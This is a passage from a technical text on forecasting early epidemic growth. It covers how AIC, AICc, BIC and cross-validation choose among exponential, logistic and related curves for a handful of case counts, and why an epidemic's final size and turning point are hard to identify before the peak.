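| Estimated parameters, k | n = 5 | n = 6 | n = 8 | n = 10 | n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (exponential) | 24 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 4 (logistic) | undefined | 40 | 13.3 | 8 | 2.7 |
| 5 (Richards) | invalid | undefined | 30 | 15 | 4.3 |

With five points, a curve with three parameters plus the noise has k = 4, and the AICc formula divides by zero. This reflects a real problem with the fit. It leaves only two degrees of freedom, and its noise estimate is close to zero so often that the expected misfit on fresh data is infinite. AICc therefore can't be calculated for this curve, and the exponential is chosen by default, even if the five counts show a perfectly clean slowdown.

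With five parameters (k) and five data points (n), AICc's correction term is −60, which rewards complexity instead of penalizing it. AICc is valid only when n is greater than k + 1, and a spreadsheet that applies it without checking this can rank an overfitted curve first.

Six points is the fewest at which AICc can score the four-parameter fit. The total penalty is then 30 higher than for the three-parameter fit, so the four-parameter fit must reduce the sum of squared residuals by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, to get a lower AICc. The factor falls to 3.2 at eight points and 1.8 at ten.

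Whether AICc can be calculated depends on how parameters are counted as well as on the number of data points. If the forecaster fixes the starting value at the first observation and counts the noise variance as a parameter, the logistic curve has k = 3 and can be scored with five points, but the Richards curve has k = 4 and cannot. Chowell and colleagues define k only as the number of model parameters. A user who takes that to exclude the noise variance would count k = 3 for the Richards curve and could score it with five points, with a correction of 24.

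### Scoring the five counts

We can apply the scores to the polynomials fitted earlier to the logarithms of 20, 31, 45, 72 and 104 cases. The table omits the constant, which is the same for every row.

| Polynomial for the log counts | k | AIC | AICc | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line (exponential growth) | 3 | −32.8 | −8.8 | −33.9 |
| Quadratic | 4 | −31.1 | undefined | −32.7 |
| Cubic | 5 | −29.4 | −89.4 (invalid) | −31.4 |
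| Quartic | 6 | −∞ | invalid | −∞ |

Among the first three rows, the exponential has the best AIC and BIC, as one would hope. But the quartic passes through every point, so its estimated noise is zero and its likelihood has no upper limit. It therefore has the best score on both criteria, even though it forecasts 0.1 cases for week eight. The penalty per parameter, 2 for AIC and 1.61 for BIC, cannot offset an infinite likelihood, so a forecaster has to exclude such curves by hand.

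The exponential scores better than the quadratic by only 1.7 in AIC and 1.3 in BIC. The quadratic fits slightly better, which lowers its score by 0.3, but its larger penalty outweighs this.

### How often do the scores pick the right curve?

If growth is truly exponential and the noise is independent and normal on the log scale, the ratio of the sums of squared residuals from a line and a quadratic has a known distribution. We can therefore calculate exactly, without simulation, how often each score selects the quadratic.

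| Number of counts | AIC | AICc | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43% | never | 48% |
| 6 | 36% | 0.02% | 38% |
| 8 | 29% | 2% | 28% |
| 10 | 25% | 5% | 22% |
| 20 | 20% | 11% | 12% |

With five counts, AIC wrongly detects a slowdown in 43 out of 100 epidemics that are not slowing. It detects real slowdowns only slightly more often. In the earlier example of a growth rate that halves over the five reports, AIC selects the quadratic in 50 out of 100 epidemics. A forecaster who initially thought the two cases equally likely should therefore raise the probability of a slowdown from 50 to only 54 per cent when AIC selects the quadratic.

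AICc errs in the opposite direction. With five or six points, it almost never reports a slowdown, whether or not there is one. This may still be better for forecasting, because the exponential had the smaller expected error in the halving example even though its shape was wrong.

AIC is unreliable because it depends on a noisy estimate of the quadratic's curvature, c. Keeping the curvature improves the forecast when the true c² exceeds σ²/14, but the square of the estimate is too large by σ²/14 on average. If σ is known, AIC favours the quadratic when the squared estimate exceeds 2σ²/14, which is the break-even value plus that average excess. This adjustment is right on average, but in any one epidemic the squared estimate can easily be off by as much as the threshold.

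The size of the score difference is no more reliable. Under a common rule of thumb, a gap of 4 is considerable evidence against the worse curve and a gap of 10 is nearly conclusive. If the true curve is exponential and the sample is large, the quadratic would lead by more than 4 in 1.4 per cent of cases and by more than 10 in 0.05 per cent. With five points, those figures rise to 16 and 5 per cent.

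Most published simulations use more observations than an early epidemic series provides. Chaurasia and Harel (2013), in *Model selection rates of information based criteria*, simulated regressions with 20 to 2,000 observations, a few true predictors and up to ten superfluous ones, with 100 data sets for each setting. With two true predictors, AIC's success rate levelled off as the sample grew, at about 85 per cent with one superfluous predictor and about 37 per cent with six. BIC's rate approached 100 per cent. At 20 observations, formulas fitted to the results give success rates of 83 per cent for AIC and 91 per cent for BIC with one superfluous predictor, and 23 and 29 per cent with six. The true effects were strong, at two and three times the noise, so nearly all of these failures came from choosing too large a model.

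Hurvich and Tsai (1993), in *A Corrected Akaike Information Criterion for Vector Autoregressive Model Selection*, found that AICc chose the number of terms in an autoregressive model better than AIC did in small samples. Choosing between growth curves is harder, however, because an exponential differs less from the first third of a logistic than autoregressive terms differ from one another.

Two curves with the same number of parameters, such as the logistic and the Gompertz, get the same penalty under AIC, AICc and BIC, so all three scores simply pick the closer fit. The usual chi-square test for the difference does not apply either, because neither curve is a special case of the other, as Findley and Wei (1989) explain in *Beyond Chi-Square*. *Information criteria and normal regression* gives a significance test of whether two curves are equally far from the unknown truth, which can be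 used instead. With only a handful of points, that test will probably find no difference.

### Akaike weights and one more report

Forecasters often convert the scores into Akaike weights, which are proportional to e^(−AIC/2) and add up to one across the curves. Burnham and Anderson (2004), in *Multimodel Inference*, treat the weights as a measure of how uncertain the selection is, and recommend drawing conclusions from the whole set of models instead of only the best-scoring one. Forecasters can also use the weights to average the curves' forecasts.

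For the five invented counts, the exponential has a weight of 70 per cent and the quadratic 30. If a sixth report gives 160 new cases, as the exponential predicts, the exponential's weight is 72 per cent. If it gives 130, the weight drops to 11 per cent and the quadratic's rises to 89. The forecasts for week eight are then 309 and 220 cases. But the shortfall of 30 cases could be random variation. If the variance of the counts is six times their mean (the overdispersion of α = 5 used earlier), the typical scatter around 160 is 31.

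AICc weights vary much less than AIC weights, but this reflects the size of the correction rather than stronger evidence from the data. With 130 cases in week six, the exponential has an AICc weight above 99.99 per cent, because the correction for the quadratic is 28 units larger. AIC and AICc therefore give nearly opposite answers, from the same six counts, about whether growth is slowing.

Link and Barker (2006) criticise Akaike weights because, read as probabilities, they imply a strong prior preference for complex models. They suggest weights based on BIC instead. The size of the implied preference depends on the number of observations, n. Each extra parameter multiplies a model's AIC weight, relative to its BIC weight, by √n/e, which is 11.6 with 1,000 observations but 0.8 with five. Link and Barker's objection is therefore sound for a large ecological survey, but with seven or fewer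 weekly counts from an epidemic, BIC weights favour complex curves more than AIC weights do.

### Running totals exaggerate the evidence

Every calculation so far assumes independent errors, but the errors in running totals are correlated because each total includes the one before it. If the errors in five weekly counts of new cases are independent and equally large, the errors in the fourth and fifth running totals have a correlation of 0.89. The likelihood still treats the five totals as independent observations. For this reason, Ma, Dushoff and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating Initial Epidemic Growth Rates*, fit new cases instead of running totals.

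Suppose the expected number of new cases is the same every week, so that the true running total is a straight line, and the forecaster fits a line and a quadratic to five running totals. AIC wrongly selects the quadratic in 56 per cent of epidemics, compared with 43 per cent when the errors are independent. As the series lengthens, the rate of false selections falls towards 16 per cent with independent errors but rises towards 100 per cent with running totals, because errors in running totals accumulate and the resulting drift looks like a curve.

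Fitting a model to running totals also makes its confidence intervals unreliable. King and colleagues simulated 500 epidemics of 39 weeks at each of three noise levels. They fitted a transmission model to the weekly cases and to the running totals to estimate R0, the average number of people each case infects at the start of an epidemic. Both kinds of fit gave about the right R0 on average. But the fits to running totals greatly understated the noise, and their 99 per cent confidence intervals contained the true R0 only about 25 per cent of the time.

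A smooth curve fitted to cumulative counts usually looks convincing, with tiny residuals and a large gap in AIC between the best curve and the next.

### Scores on different scales

AIC values are comparable only between models fitted to the same data, and taking logarithms of the counts changes the data. For the five invented counts, an exponential fitted to the logs has an AIC of −32.8, while almost the same curve fitted directly to the counts by least squares has an AIC of 8.4. The 41-point difference arises because the logs are smaller numbers with smaller residuals.

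To put the log fit on the original scale, the forecaster adds to its AIC twice the sum of the logarithms of the counts, which is 38.3 here. The AIC becomes 5.5, about three points better than the direct fit's. The remaining gap is mild evidence that the noise grows in proportion to the counts.

Comparing AIC values for raw and logged data is a mistake that recurs on statistical mailing lists. In *GLM query* (Ripley, 1999), a user had found an AIC of −70.0 for a model of national income data where a textbook gave 254.3. Ripley guessed that the user's value referred to the logs and calculated the correction as 324.4, which accounts for the gap almost exactly. In *AIC for lognormal model* (2006), a user reported an AIC of 19,760 for a linear model and −7,862 for the same model fitted to logs, although plots showed that the log version fitted only somewhat better.

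Constants in the AIC formula cause similar confusion. Hyndman shows two R functions returning 275.6 and −8.2 for the same regression, because one includes the constant and the other drops it. A forecaster who fits the exponential in one package and the logistic in another can get a meaningless ranking. AIC also requires a maximised likelihood, as Hyndsight's *Facts and fallacies of the AIC* (2013) notes, so a forecaster who fits a curve by least squares cannot then compute its AIC from a Poisson likelihood.

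### Cross-validation with eight points

Cross-validation tests prediction directly and needs no penalty formula. The leave-one-out version removes each count in turn, fits the curve to the others and records the error in predicting the removed count. For the five invented counts, the typical error on the log scale is 3.3 per cent for the exponential, 5.0 per cent for the quadratic and 24 per cent for the cubic. The quartic cannot be tested this way because it needs five points and only four remain. This is a better result than that of AIC, which ranks the quartic best by an infinite margin, and it shows that cross-validation can expose the worst overfitting in a tiny series.

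But three of those five tests predict a count that lies between known counts. Forecasting requires extrapolation, so a more relevant test holds out the most recent counts. Suppose there are eight weekly counts of an epidemic that is growing exponentially. The forecaster fits the line and the quadratic to the first seven and keeps whichever comes closer to the eighth. The quadratic's forecast has exactly twice the expected squared error, yet it comes closer in 35 per cent of epidemics because the comparison depends on a single noisy count. With eight points, AIC wrongly picks the quadratic in 29 per cent of cases and AICc in 2 per cent.

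Holding out more counts gives more data for comparing the curves but leaves less for fitting them. If the forecaster holds out the last three of eight counts, each curve is fitted to only five, so the test measures how the quadratic performs with five points. At a noise level of 0.2, the break-even slowdown is 0.107 per week each week with five points but only 0.031 with eight. If the slowdown is between those values, the quadratic is justified on the full series, but the test will tend to reject it.

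*Forecasting very short time series*, a section of an online textbook, recommends AICc when a series is too short to spare any test data. It describes AICc as a stand-in for the squared error of a forecast one step ahead. However, the choice of curve matters least at that horizon. In the section's own trial on 144 series with fewer than 20 observations, automatic selection chose a model with zero or one parameter for most of them. Short series rarely support more parameters, whatever process generated them.

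However the data are split, the held-out counts come from the same phase of the epidemic as the fitted ones. If all eight weeks fall in the period of rapid growth, predicting weeks six to eight well is evidence only about rapid growth. For example, if an epidemic grows at 0.41 per week and has reached 1,000 cases, a logistic curve with a final size of 100,000 differs from an exponential by about 2 per cent in that week's new cases, far too little to detect in a held-out count. The logistic's weekly new cases peak about eleven weeks later, while the exponential's keep climbing. Telling the two curves apart requires later counts, which do not exist yet.

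Health authorities are most likely to revise the newest counts, as late results come in. A curve that bends downward may score best on the hold-out test only because last week's total is incomplete.

### Four curves on 37 outbreaks

If the current data are too limited to choose a curve, past epidemics might help. Bürger, Chowell and Lara-Diaz (2019), in *Comparative analysis of phenomenological growth models applied to epidemic outbreaks*, fitted four curves to 37 outbreaks, including 25 of Ebola and others of measles, plague, cholera, Zika and foot-and-mouth disease. The curves were the logistic, the Gompertz and a generalized version of each with an added deceleration parameter, p. They fitted the curves to new cases by least squares and compared the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared residual.

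The generalized logistic had the lowest error, or tied for it, in 30 outbreaks, and the generalized Gompertz had the lowest in the other seven. The generalized logistic was certain to do at least as well as the logistic, because the logistic is a special case of it and the comparison included no penalty for the extra parameter. Comparing the simple logistic and Gompertz curves is fairer, because each has two parameters. The Gompertz fitted more closely in 27 outbreaks and the logistic in 10.

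We can add the missing penalty by applying AICc to the errors and series lengths that Bürger and colleagues report, assuming independent normal noise. A three-parameter curve has the lowest error outright in 31 outbreaks but the lowest AICc in only 22. In the other 15, a two-parameter curve is preferred because of the penalty or an exact tie. Four of the series have fewer than 20 points. The winner changes from a three-parameter curve to a two-parameter one in three of them, but not in Uganda's 2000 Ebola outbreak, which has 18 weekly counts.

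These series have 13 to 121 points each and cover whole epidemics, including the peak and decline. Even so, they don't show whether early growth was exponential. The logistic and Gompertz families fit the epidemics almost equally well, but the estimate of p was 1, meaning exponential early growth, in only four outbreaks with the logistic family and in 24 with the Gompertz family. For the Guinean district of Forécariah, with 51 weekly counts, the bootstrap estimates for the generalized Gompertz model fell into two clusters, apparently because p and the decay rate b can compensate for each other.

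Bürger and colleagues compared how well the curves describe epidemics, not how well they forecast them, and left calibration on early data to future research. In week six, the scores cannot separate a logistic from a Gompertz, so the 27 to 10 record is a reason for a forecaster to start with a curve in which the epidemic peaks before reaching half its final size. That reason is weaker than it looks, because 23 of the 37 series are districts in the West African Ebola epidemic that began in 2013, so they are not 23 independent trials.

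## What can data from before the peak say about slowing and final size?

A forecaster who chooses a saturating curve must also estimate its final size, K, from the same few counts. A parameter is structurally identifiable if unlimited, error-free data would determine it. It is practically identifiable if the available data, with their noise and short span, narrow it to a useful range. The parameters of the common growth curves are structurally identifiable, but K is usually not practically identifiable before the peak.

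### Two final sizes, nearly the same counts

Suppose an epidemic starts with 10 cases and initially grows at a rate of 0.7 per week, doubling about once a week. The table shows the running total of cases if the epidemic follows a logistic curve with a final size of 10,000, a logistic curve with a final size of 100,000, or an exponential curve.

| Week | Logistic, K = 10,000 | Logistic, K = 100,000 | Exponential |
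|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 162 | 164 | 164 |
| 6 | 626 | 663 | 667 |
| 8 | 2,130 | 2,633 | 2,704 |
| 10 | 5,233 | 9,883 | 10,966 |
| 12 | 8,166 | 30,784 | 44,471 |

At week six the two logistic totals differ by 37 cases, or 6 per cent, although one epidemic will become ten times as large as the other. The totals are similar because the factor (1 − C/K) is still close to 1 in both. It has lowered the growth rate from 0.70 to 0.66 per week in the epidemic with 626 cases and a ceiling of 10,000, and to 0.695 in the one with a ceiling of 100,000.

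Noise easily hides a gap of this size. In week six there are 305 new cases in the smaller epidemic, 332 in the larger one and 336 under the exponential. With Poisson noise, the standard deviation around 332 is about 18 cases. If the variance is six times the mean, as in the earlier example of overdispersion (α = 5), it is about 45 cases, which is more than the gap between any two of the curves.

The forecaster also has to estimate the growth rate, which makes the curves even harder to tell apart. An exponential with a rate of 0.68 per week and a slightly different starting level stays within about 2 per cent of the smaller epidemic's new cases in all six weeks. To detect the ceiling of 10,000, a forecaster would have to notice differences that small in counts of 10 to 300.

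### How quickly the range for K narrows

We can calculate roughly how well a forecaster could estimate K under favourable conditions. Suppose the epidemic with K = 10,000 follows a logistic curve exactly and the forecaster knows the starting total, so only r and K are left to estimate. Working with 1/K is easier because it is zero for an epidemic with no ceiling.

After six weeks, the estimate of 1/K has a standard error of about 0.00017 if the noise is Poisson, which is larger than the true value of 0.0001. The 95 per cent interval for K runs from about 2,300 cases to infinity. The best-fitting curve would have no ceiling in 28 per cent of such epidemics, and in 41 per cent with the overdispersed counts.

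| Weeks of data | 95% interval for K, Poisson noise | 95% interval for K, variance six times the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2,300 to no upper limit | 1,100 to no upper limit |
| 8 | 7,100 to 16,700 | 5,000 to about 500,000 |
| 10 | 9,400 to 10,700 | 8,700 to 11,800 |

New cases peak just before week ten. With clean counts, K can be estimated about two weeks earlier, because the total is then a fifth of K and the slowdown is visible, but with overdispersed counts the forecaster has to wait until about the peak. The final sizes a forecaster publishes at weeks six and ten may differ by a factor of ten, even if the forecaster made no mistake.

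### The three-parameter objection

In principle, three exact totals are enough to determine K, because a logistic curve has only three parameters (the starting value, r and K). In the example, the totals at weeks 0, 3 and 6 are 10, 81.1 and 625.8 after rounding, and solving the equations with the exact values gives K = 10,000.

The solution is very sensitive to small errors in the totals. The same equations give a K of about 4,800 if the week-six total is 5 per cent too low, and more than 900,000 if it is 5 per cent too high. At 5.1 per cent too high, no ceiling fits. Poisson scatter alone is about 4 per cent of a total of 626. The three-parameter argument therefore establishes only structural identifiability.

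More data would reduce this problem, since independent noise averages out over many counts. Stuart Armstrong concedes in the online post *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* that, with independent noise and enough points, a forecaster can eventually tell a logistic curve from an exponential. His main argument is that the forecaster does not know the epidemic follows a logistic curve, and many other S-shaped curves, or sigmoids, start in the same way.

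Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, develop this argument formally. They write the growth of any sigmoid as

dC/dt = r × H(C) × C

where H is a damping term that starts at 1 when there are few cases and falls to 0 at the ceiling. In the logistic curve, H is the straight line 1 − C/K. Early counts provide good information about r but very little about H, because H is still close to 1. The peak and the final size depend on how H behaves later, at totals the epidemic has not reached.

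As Armstrong's post explains, the straight line follows if everyone has the same number of friends, picked at random from the whole population, and meets them equally often. When half the population has been infected, half of each patient's contacts are no longer susceptible, so growth per case falls by half. In reality, friends tend to know each other, some people have many more contacts than others, and people change their behaviour during an epidemic. Each of these gives H a different shape.

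*Sigmoids behaving badly* includes one damping term that reduces growth only after the total reaches half the ceiling. With our numbers and a ceiling of 10,000, this epidemic is exactly exponential until it reaches 5,000 cases, late in week nine, when new cases peak and begin to decline. Data from the first eight weeks, however plentiful or precise, would therefore contain no sign of the coming peak.

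Fitting a logistic to those eight weeks would be worse than admitting that the final size is unknown. The counts would look purely exponential, and because a logistic slows from the start, the lack of visible slowing would lead to a high estimate of the ceiling, K. With Poisson noise, the typical 95 per cent interval for K would start at about 28,000, nearly three times the true final size. Sandberg and colleagues call the result of such a fit "spurious certainty" because its precision comes from the choice of curve and not from the counts.

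They also give an example with an explicit mechanism. Two simulated epidemics each spread through a population split into a small group, with a tenth of the people, and a large group with the rest. In one epidemic, 30 per cent of the small group and 80 per cent of the large group are immune, and everyone becomes infectious a day after infection. In the other, 10 per cent of the small group and nobody in the large group is immune, but people in the large group take ten days to become infectious. The running totals are indistinguishable for about 18 days and then diverge strongly. Any forecast made from the counts in those 18 days would have been the same for both epidemics.

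The three-parameter objection holds only if a forecaster has good grounds for a particular H. Early counts then constrain K by the amounts shown in the table above. For a new outbreak, those grounds have to come from outside the case counts.

### Do early estimates come out too low or too high?

Sandberg and colleagues report that early fits tend to place the turning point close to the present and the ceiling, K, near twice the current total. This is because a logistic curve reaches half of K at its turning point. A temporary dip in the counts is enough to produce such a fit. They advise forecasters to treat a pre-peak estimate of K as a lower bound if damping is likely to start late, and as an upper bound if it is likely to start early.

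*Sigmoids behaving badly* gives examples of COVID-19 forecasts, most of which were too low. In one, a peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 used a logistic model to forecast that the pandemic would peak in late October 2020, with 14.12 million infections worldwide in total. The actual count was at least ten times as high by the time *Sigmoids behaving badly* appeared. The forecast failed partly because of second and third waves, which a single S-shaped curve cannot represent.

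Sandberg and colleagues' simulation with five data points looks more encouraging than it should. They sampled a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 at five times before its turning point and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. They then estimated the ceiling with a Bayesian method, which starts from a range of plausible values and reweights them according to the data. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. But the method started by treating every ceiling between 0 and 2 as equally likely, and the average of that range is 1, so it would have given the right answer with no data. The first three of the five points are also below the noise level, so the estimates must have depended heavily on the starting range.

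Early estimates can also be far too high. Noise that steepens the curve pushes the best-fitting K towards infinity, and a computer search then stops at whatever upper limit the forecaster has set. In the logistic example, the errors in 1/K are roughly symmetric around the true value. When converted to K, they become either modest underestimates or enormous overestimates, so the average of K over many fits is meaningless.

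### Simulated epidemics with known parameters

Identifiability studies generate counts from a curve with known parameters, add noise, refit the curve and compare the estimates with the true values. Two recent studies, both co-authored by Gerardo Chowell, appear to disagree about K.

Liyanage, Chowell and colleagues (2025), in *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting*, examined six models: the generalized growth, generalized logistic, Richards, generalized Richards and Gompertz curves, and a transmission model with uneven mixing. They first proved algebraically that exact incidence data would determine every parameter, provided that the population size is known in the transmission model. They then fitted all but the generalized growth model to weekly or daily counts of mpox, COVID-19 or Ebola. Treating the fitted values as the truth,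 they generated 1,000 noisy data sets at each of four noise levels, from 1 to 20 per cent. They classed a parameter as practically identifiable if its average error was no more than ten times the noise level. All five models met this lenient standard.

This result has little bearing on the first weeks of an epidemic, because the data sets covered whole outbreaks. Once an epidemic is over, K is close to the sum of the counts, and almost any saturating curve will recover it.

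Liyanage and colleagues also report a precision that is hard to believe. For the Richards curve fitted to mpox, the interval for K at 20 per cent noise runs from 28,998 to 29,002. If each of about 30 weekly counts had an independent error of 20 per cent, their sum would be uncertain by at least 1,000 cases. The reported width is roughly what we would expect if the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 cases instead of 20 per cent of each count, which would make the simulations nearly noise-free.

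To test early data directly, Karami and colleagues simulated daily counts and fitted each curve to the first 20 days, then to the first 30, and so on. They repeated this with 500 data sets for every setting. For each fit they calculated a 95 per cent interval by bootstrap, generating new data sets from the fitted curve and refitting the curve to them. Their Practical Identifiability Index is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the interval's upper end to its lower end. An index of 1 means that the ends differ by a factor of ten, and an index of 0.1 means a factor of 1.26.

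Their generalized logistic epidemic started with 6 cases and had r = 0.16 per day, p = 0.98 and K = 20,000, so it peaked at about day 57. The table gives the typical intervals after 20 days.

| Noise in the daily counts | Interval for r (true value 0.16) | Interval for p (true value 0.98) | Interval for K (true value 20,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 0.142 to 0.352 | 0.74 to 1.00 | 12,766 to 991,896 |
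| Variance 6 times the mean | 0.128 to 0.826 | 0.48 to 1.00 | 73,369 to 957,627 |
| Variance 11 times the mean | 0.116 to 1.266 | 0.35 to 1.00 | 74,193 to 962,478 |

The search allowed no K above 1,000,000, and this limit set the upper ends of the intervals. Under Poisson noise, the typical best estimate was 967,082, or 48 times the true value. In the two noisier settings, the typical interval did not contain the true K. It was also narrower on the index than the Poisson interval, because both ends had moved towards the limit. A narrow interval for K can therefore be a sign that the fit has failed.

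The interval for the growth rate narrowed first. Under Poisson noise, its ends differed by less than a factor of ten from day 20. The interval for K became that narrow only at day 50 with Poisson noise and at day 60 with the noisier counts, just before or just after the peak. This agrees with the logistic example above, in which K became estimable shortly before the peak with clean counts and around the peak with noisy ones. Karami and colleagues write that estimating K requires data "near or beyond the peak".

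Even late intervals for K may be unreliable. By day 90, the typical interval was less than one case wide, although Poisson scatter in a total of 20,000 is about 140 cases. Those intervals contained the true K in 76 per cent of the Poisson data sets and 42 per cent of the noisiest ones. For its real example, the 1918 influenza epidemic in San Francisco, the study restricted K to between 28,310 and 30,000, a range chosen from the size of the whole wave. That example therefore cannot show whether a forecaster could have estimated K in advance.

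### Forecasting the turning point

For public health planning, the date of the peak may matter more than K. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) argue in *Predictability* that no one can precisely forecast the turning point and end of an epidemic while it is still spreading. They reason that exponential growth magnifies small differences, so forecasts are reliable over a short horizon, after which the possible trajectories spread apart extremely fast. They also argue that the end cannot be predicted with certainty even after the turning point has passed.

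A forecaster may not need certainty and may be content with a range. In the logistic example with Poisson noise, eight weeks of data put the peak between about week nine and week eleven. That range is useful only if the logistic model is right. In the epidemic whose damping starts abruptly at half the ceiling, new cases would already be falling in week nine, while the logistic fit would place the peak in week eleven at the earliest.

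Alberti and Faranda (2020), in *On the uncertainty of real-time predictions of epidemic growths*, fitted logistic curves to the running totals of confirmed COVID-19 cases in China and Italy, using the first 7, 14 or 30 days of each series. They compared each fitted curve with the recorded totals using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions, and rejected fits with a gap above 0.23. For China as a whole, the gap was 0.75 with 7 days of data, 0.50 with 14 and 0.10 with 30. The results for Hubei, Beijing and Yunnan were similar.

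The 30-day window in China ran to 21 February. Growth there had peaked within about 20 days of the first restrictions on 23 January, so the successful fits included the turning point. In Italy, 30 days of data ended at an earlier phase of the epidemic, on 23 March, which was close to the peak in the north and before it in the south. In every Italian region the paper describes, the logistic curves predicted the following days' infections poorly.

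Lockdowns complicate the comparison, as Alberti and Faranda acknowledge. Restrictions lower transmission partway through the series, so the counts come from a mixture of curves. An early forecast of K in China would have had to account for government policy as much as for the virus.

### Estimating the slowing parameter p

The deceleration parameter p of the generalized growth model is easier to estimate from early data than K, because a p below 1 slows growth from the first case, whereas a ceiling hardly affects growth until the total is a sizeable fraction of K. At p = 0.9, the growth rate falls by 21 per cent each time the total multiplies by ten. Early counts can therefore help estimate p, though they still give no information about a peak.

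Taking logarithms of the growth rule, dC/dt = rC^p, shows where the information comes from:

ln(new cases) = ln r + p × ln(total cases)

On a plot of the logarithm of new cases against the logarithm of the running total, p is the slope of a straight line. A forecaster can estimate a slope more precisely when the points span a wider range, so the precision of p depends mainly on the factor by which the total has grown.

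Suppose there are five counts, the total has grown tenfold, and each count scatters by 20 per cent. If we ignore the smaller errors in the totals, the 95 per cent interval for p extends 0.35 on either side of the estimate. For a truly exponential epidemic (p = 1), a typical interval would start at 0.65. With the same scatter, the half-width falls to 0.20 for ten counts over tenfold growth and to 0.17 for five counts over hundredfold growth. Overdispersion widens the interval. If it makes the variance six times larger, the half-width for five counts and tenfold growth becomes 0.86, which covers nearly the whole range from constant incidence to exponential growth.

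In Britain's 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic, the estimate of p became more precise as data accumulated. Foot-and-mouth is a disease of livestock, and the cases here are infected farms, 2,026 in all. Shanafelt, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK*, fitted the generalized growth model to progressively longer stretches of the daily notifications. With 10 to 15 days of data, the interval for p ran from about 0.5 to 1.0, so the counts were compatible with exponential growth and with much slower growth. With 20, 25 or 30 days, all before notifications peaked on day 43, the estimate was about 0.6 and the interval lay well below 1.

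A range of 0.5 to 1.0 for p allows very different forecasts. Suppose an outbreak had gone from one farm to 50 in 15 days. By day 25, the total would be about 124 farms with p = 0.5 and about 680 with p = 1. By day 43, the totals would be about 340 and 74,000. If p is below 1, a forecast that assumes exponential growth will be too high, and the error grows with the horizon.

The later estimate of 0.6 may not be a more precise estimate of the same quantity. Britain banned local livestock movements on 21 February and all movements nationally on 23 February, roughly days 15 and 17 of the series. The fits that gave 0.6 were the first to include days after the bans. Shanafelt and colleagues think the bans, and later the culling of neighbouring farms, probably contributed to the slowdown, though they expect the effect of the bans to have been delayed. If so, p reflected the response to the disease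 as well as its natural spread, and a forecast based on 0.6 assumed that the response would keep working at the same pace.

The intervals are also likely to be too narrow because the bootstrap used Poisson noise. The disease spreads in clusters between neighbouring farms and through livestock markets, so notifications probably varied more than Poisson noise would.

A short series can sometimes rule out exponential growth if the slowdown is strong. For Uruguay's foot-and-mouth epidemic, also in 2001, 11 days of data gave an estimate for p of 0.42, with an interval from 0.27 to 0.58, according to the same paper. Exponential growth is harder to rule out when p lies between about 0.8 and 1, because the early counts barely differ even though the forecasts differ greatly after a month.

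Overdispersion makes these cases even harder. Ganyani, Faes and Hens (2020), in *Inference of the generalized-growth model via maximum likelihood estimation*, simulated outbreaks with exponential and slower growth and measured how often Poisson and negative binomial fits put an outbreak in the wrong category. They found that overdispersion could impair the classification even when the fitted model allowed for it. Choosing the right noise distribution gives an interval that better reflects the uncertainty, but it cannot restore information lost to noise. They illustrated the problem on five real outbreaks and advise caution in interpreting p when counts are overdispersed.

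Karami and colleagues simulated epidemics from the generalized growth model with p = 0.98, which is nearly exponential, and fitted the first 20 daily counts. The typical interval for p ran from 0.60 to 1.00 with Poisson noise, from 0.20 to 1.00 when the variance was six times the mean, and from 0 to 1, the full range the model allows, when the variance was eleven times the mean. By day 50, the interval in the noisiest setting had narrowed to between 0.94 and 1.00.

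Estimating p to find out whether growth is slowing also makes r less certain, because a higher r with a lower p produces nearly the same early curve. With 20 days of Poisson counts and a true r of 0.14, the exponential curve gave an interval for r of 0.127 to 0.151. The generalized growth model gave 0.123 to 0.419, which is about twelve times as wide.

### Mpox in the United States, 2022

The 2022 mpox epidemic shows how a narrow range for K, the final size, can mislead. A Richards curve fitted to the first ten weeks of US counts put the final size between about 8,300 and 11,000 cases. By early 2023, the United States had recorded about 30,000, nearly three times the upper end of that range.

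The upper end of the range is only 1.3 times the lower end, so anyone reading it would have thought K was well known. Such ranges usually reflect the noise around one fitted curve, but not the possibility that the epidemic will follow a curve with a different shape or that a slowdown in the latest counts is temporary.

When Liyanage and colleagues fitted five models to a complete mpox series, the Richards curve had the lowest AIC. It gave a final size, K, of 29,000, and its parameter a was 0.36, which puts the peak at the point where cumulative cases reach about 43 per cent of K. Even with this well-suited curve, the estimate of K made in the tenth week was too low by a factor of about three, because the counts that determine K came later.

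## When is an exponential the right choice, and for how long?

Early counts are rarely enough to estimate an epidemic's upper limit, so a forecaster may prefer the exponential, which has no limit and needs only a starting level and a growth rate, r. It is also justified by more than its fit to the data, because a disease that spreads under constant conditions grows exponentially. It is a good choice for forecasts about two or three doubling times ahead. Beyond that, small errors in r and small changes in transmission cause large forecast errors.

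### From infections to a growth rate

Suppose each case infects R others, and each of those infections happens exactly one generation interval, T, after the case's own infection. One case leads to R new cases after time T, R² after 2T and R³ after 3T. New cases at time t are therefore proportional to R^(t/T), which is an exponential with

r = ln R / T

If R = 2 and T = 7 days, r is 0.099 per day and cases double every seven days.

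Real generation intervals vary. To include this, Ma adds up the infections that come from everyone who caught the disease earlier. Let c(t) be the number of new infections at time t, and let w(a) be the share of a person's onward infections that happen a days after that person's own infection. While nearly everyone is still susceptible,

c(t) = R ∫ c(t − a) w(a) da

Substituting c(t) = c(0)e^(rt) and dividing both sides by it gives

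1 = R ∫ e^(−ra) w(a) da

So R and the distribution of generation intervals together determine r. The number of cases at the start drops out.

Many models divide an infection into a latent period, before the person becomes infectious, and an infectious period. If both periods follow exponential distributions, with means L and D, the equation becomes R = (1 + rL)(1 + rD). Ma and colleagues simulated epidemics with a latent period of 2 days, an infectious period of 5 days and R = 2. These values give r = 0.12 per day, a doubling time of 5.7 days. The mean generation interval is still 7 days, but cases double sooner than with a fixed 7-day interval because the earliest onward infections start new chains sooner.

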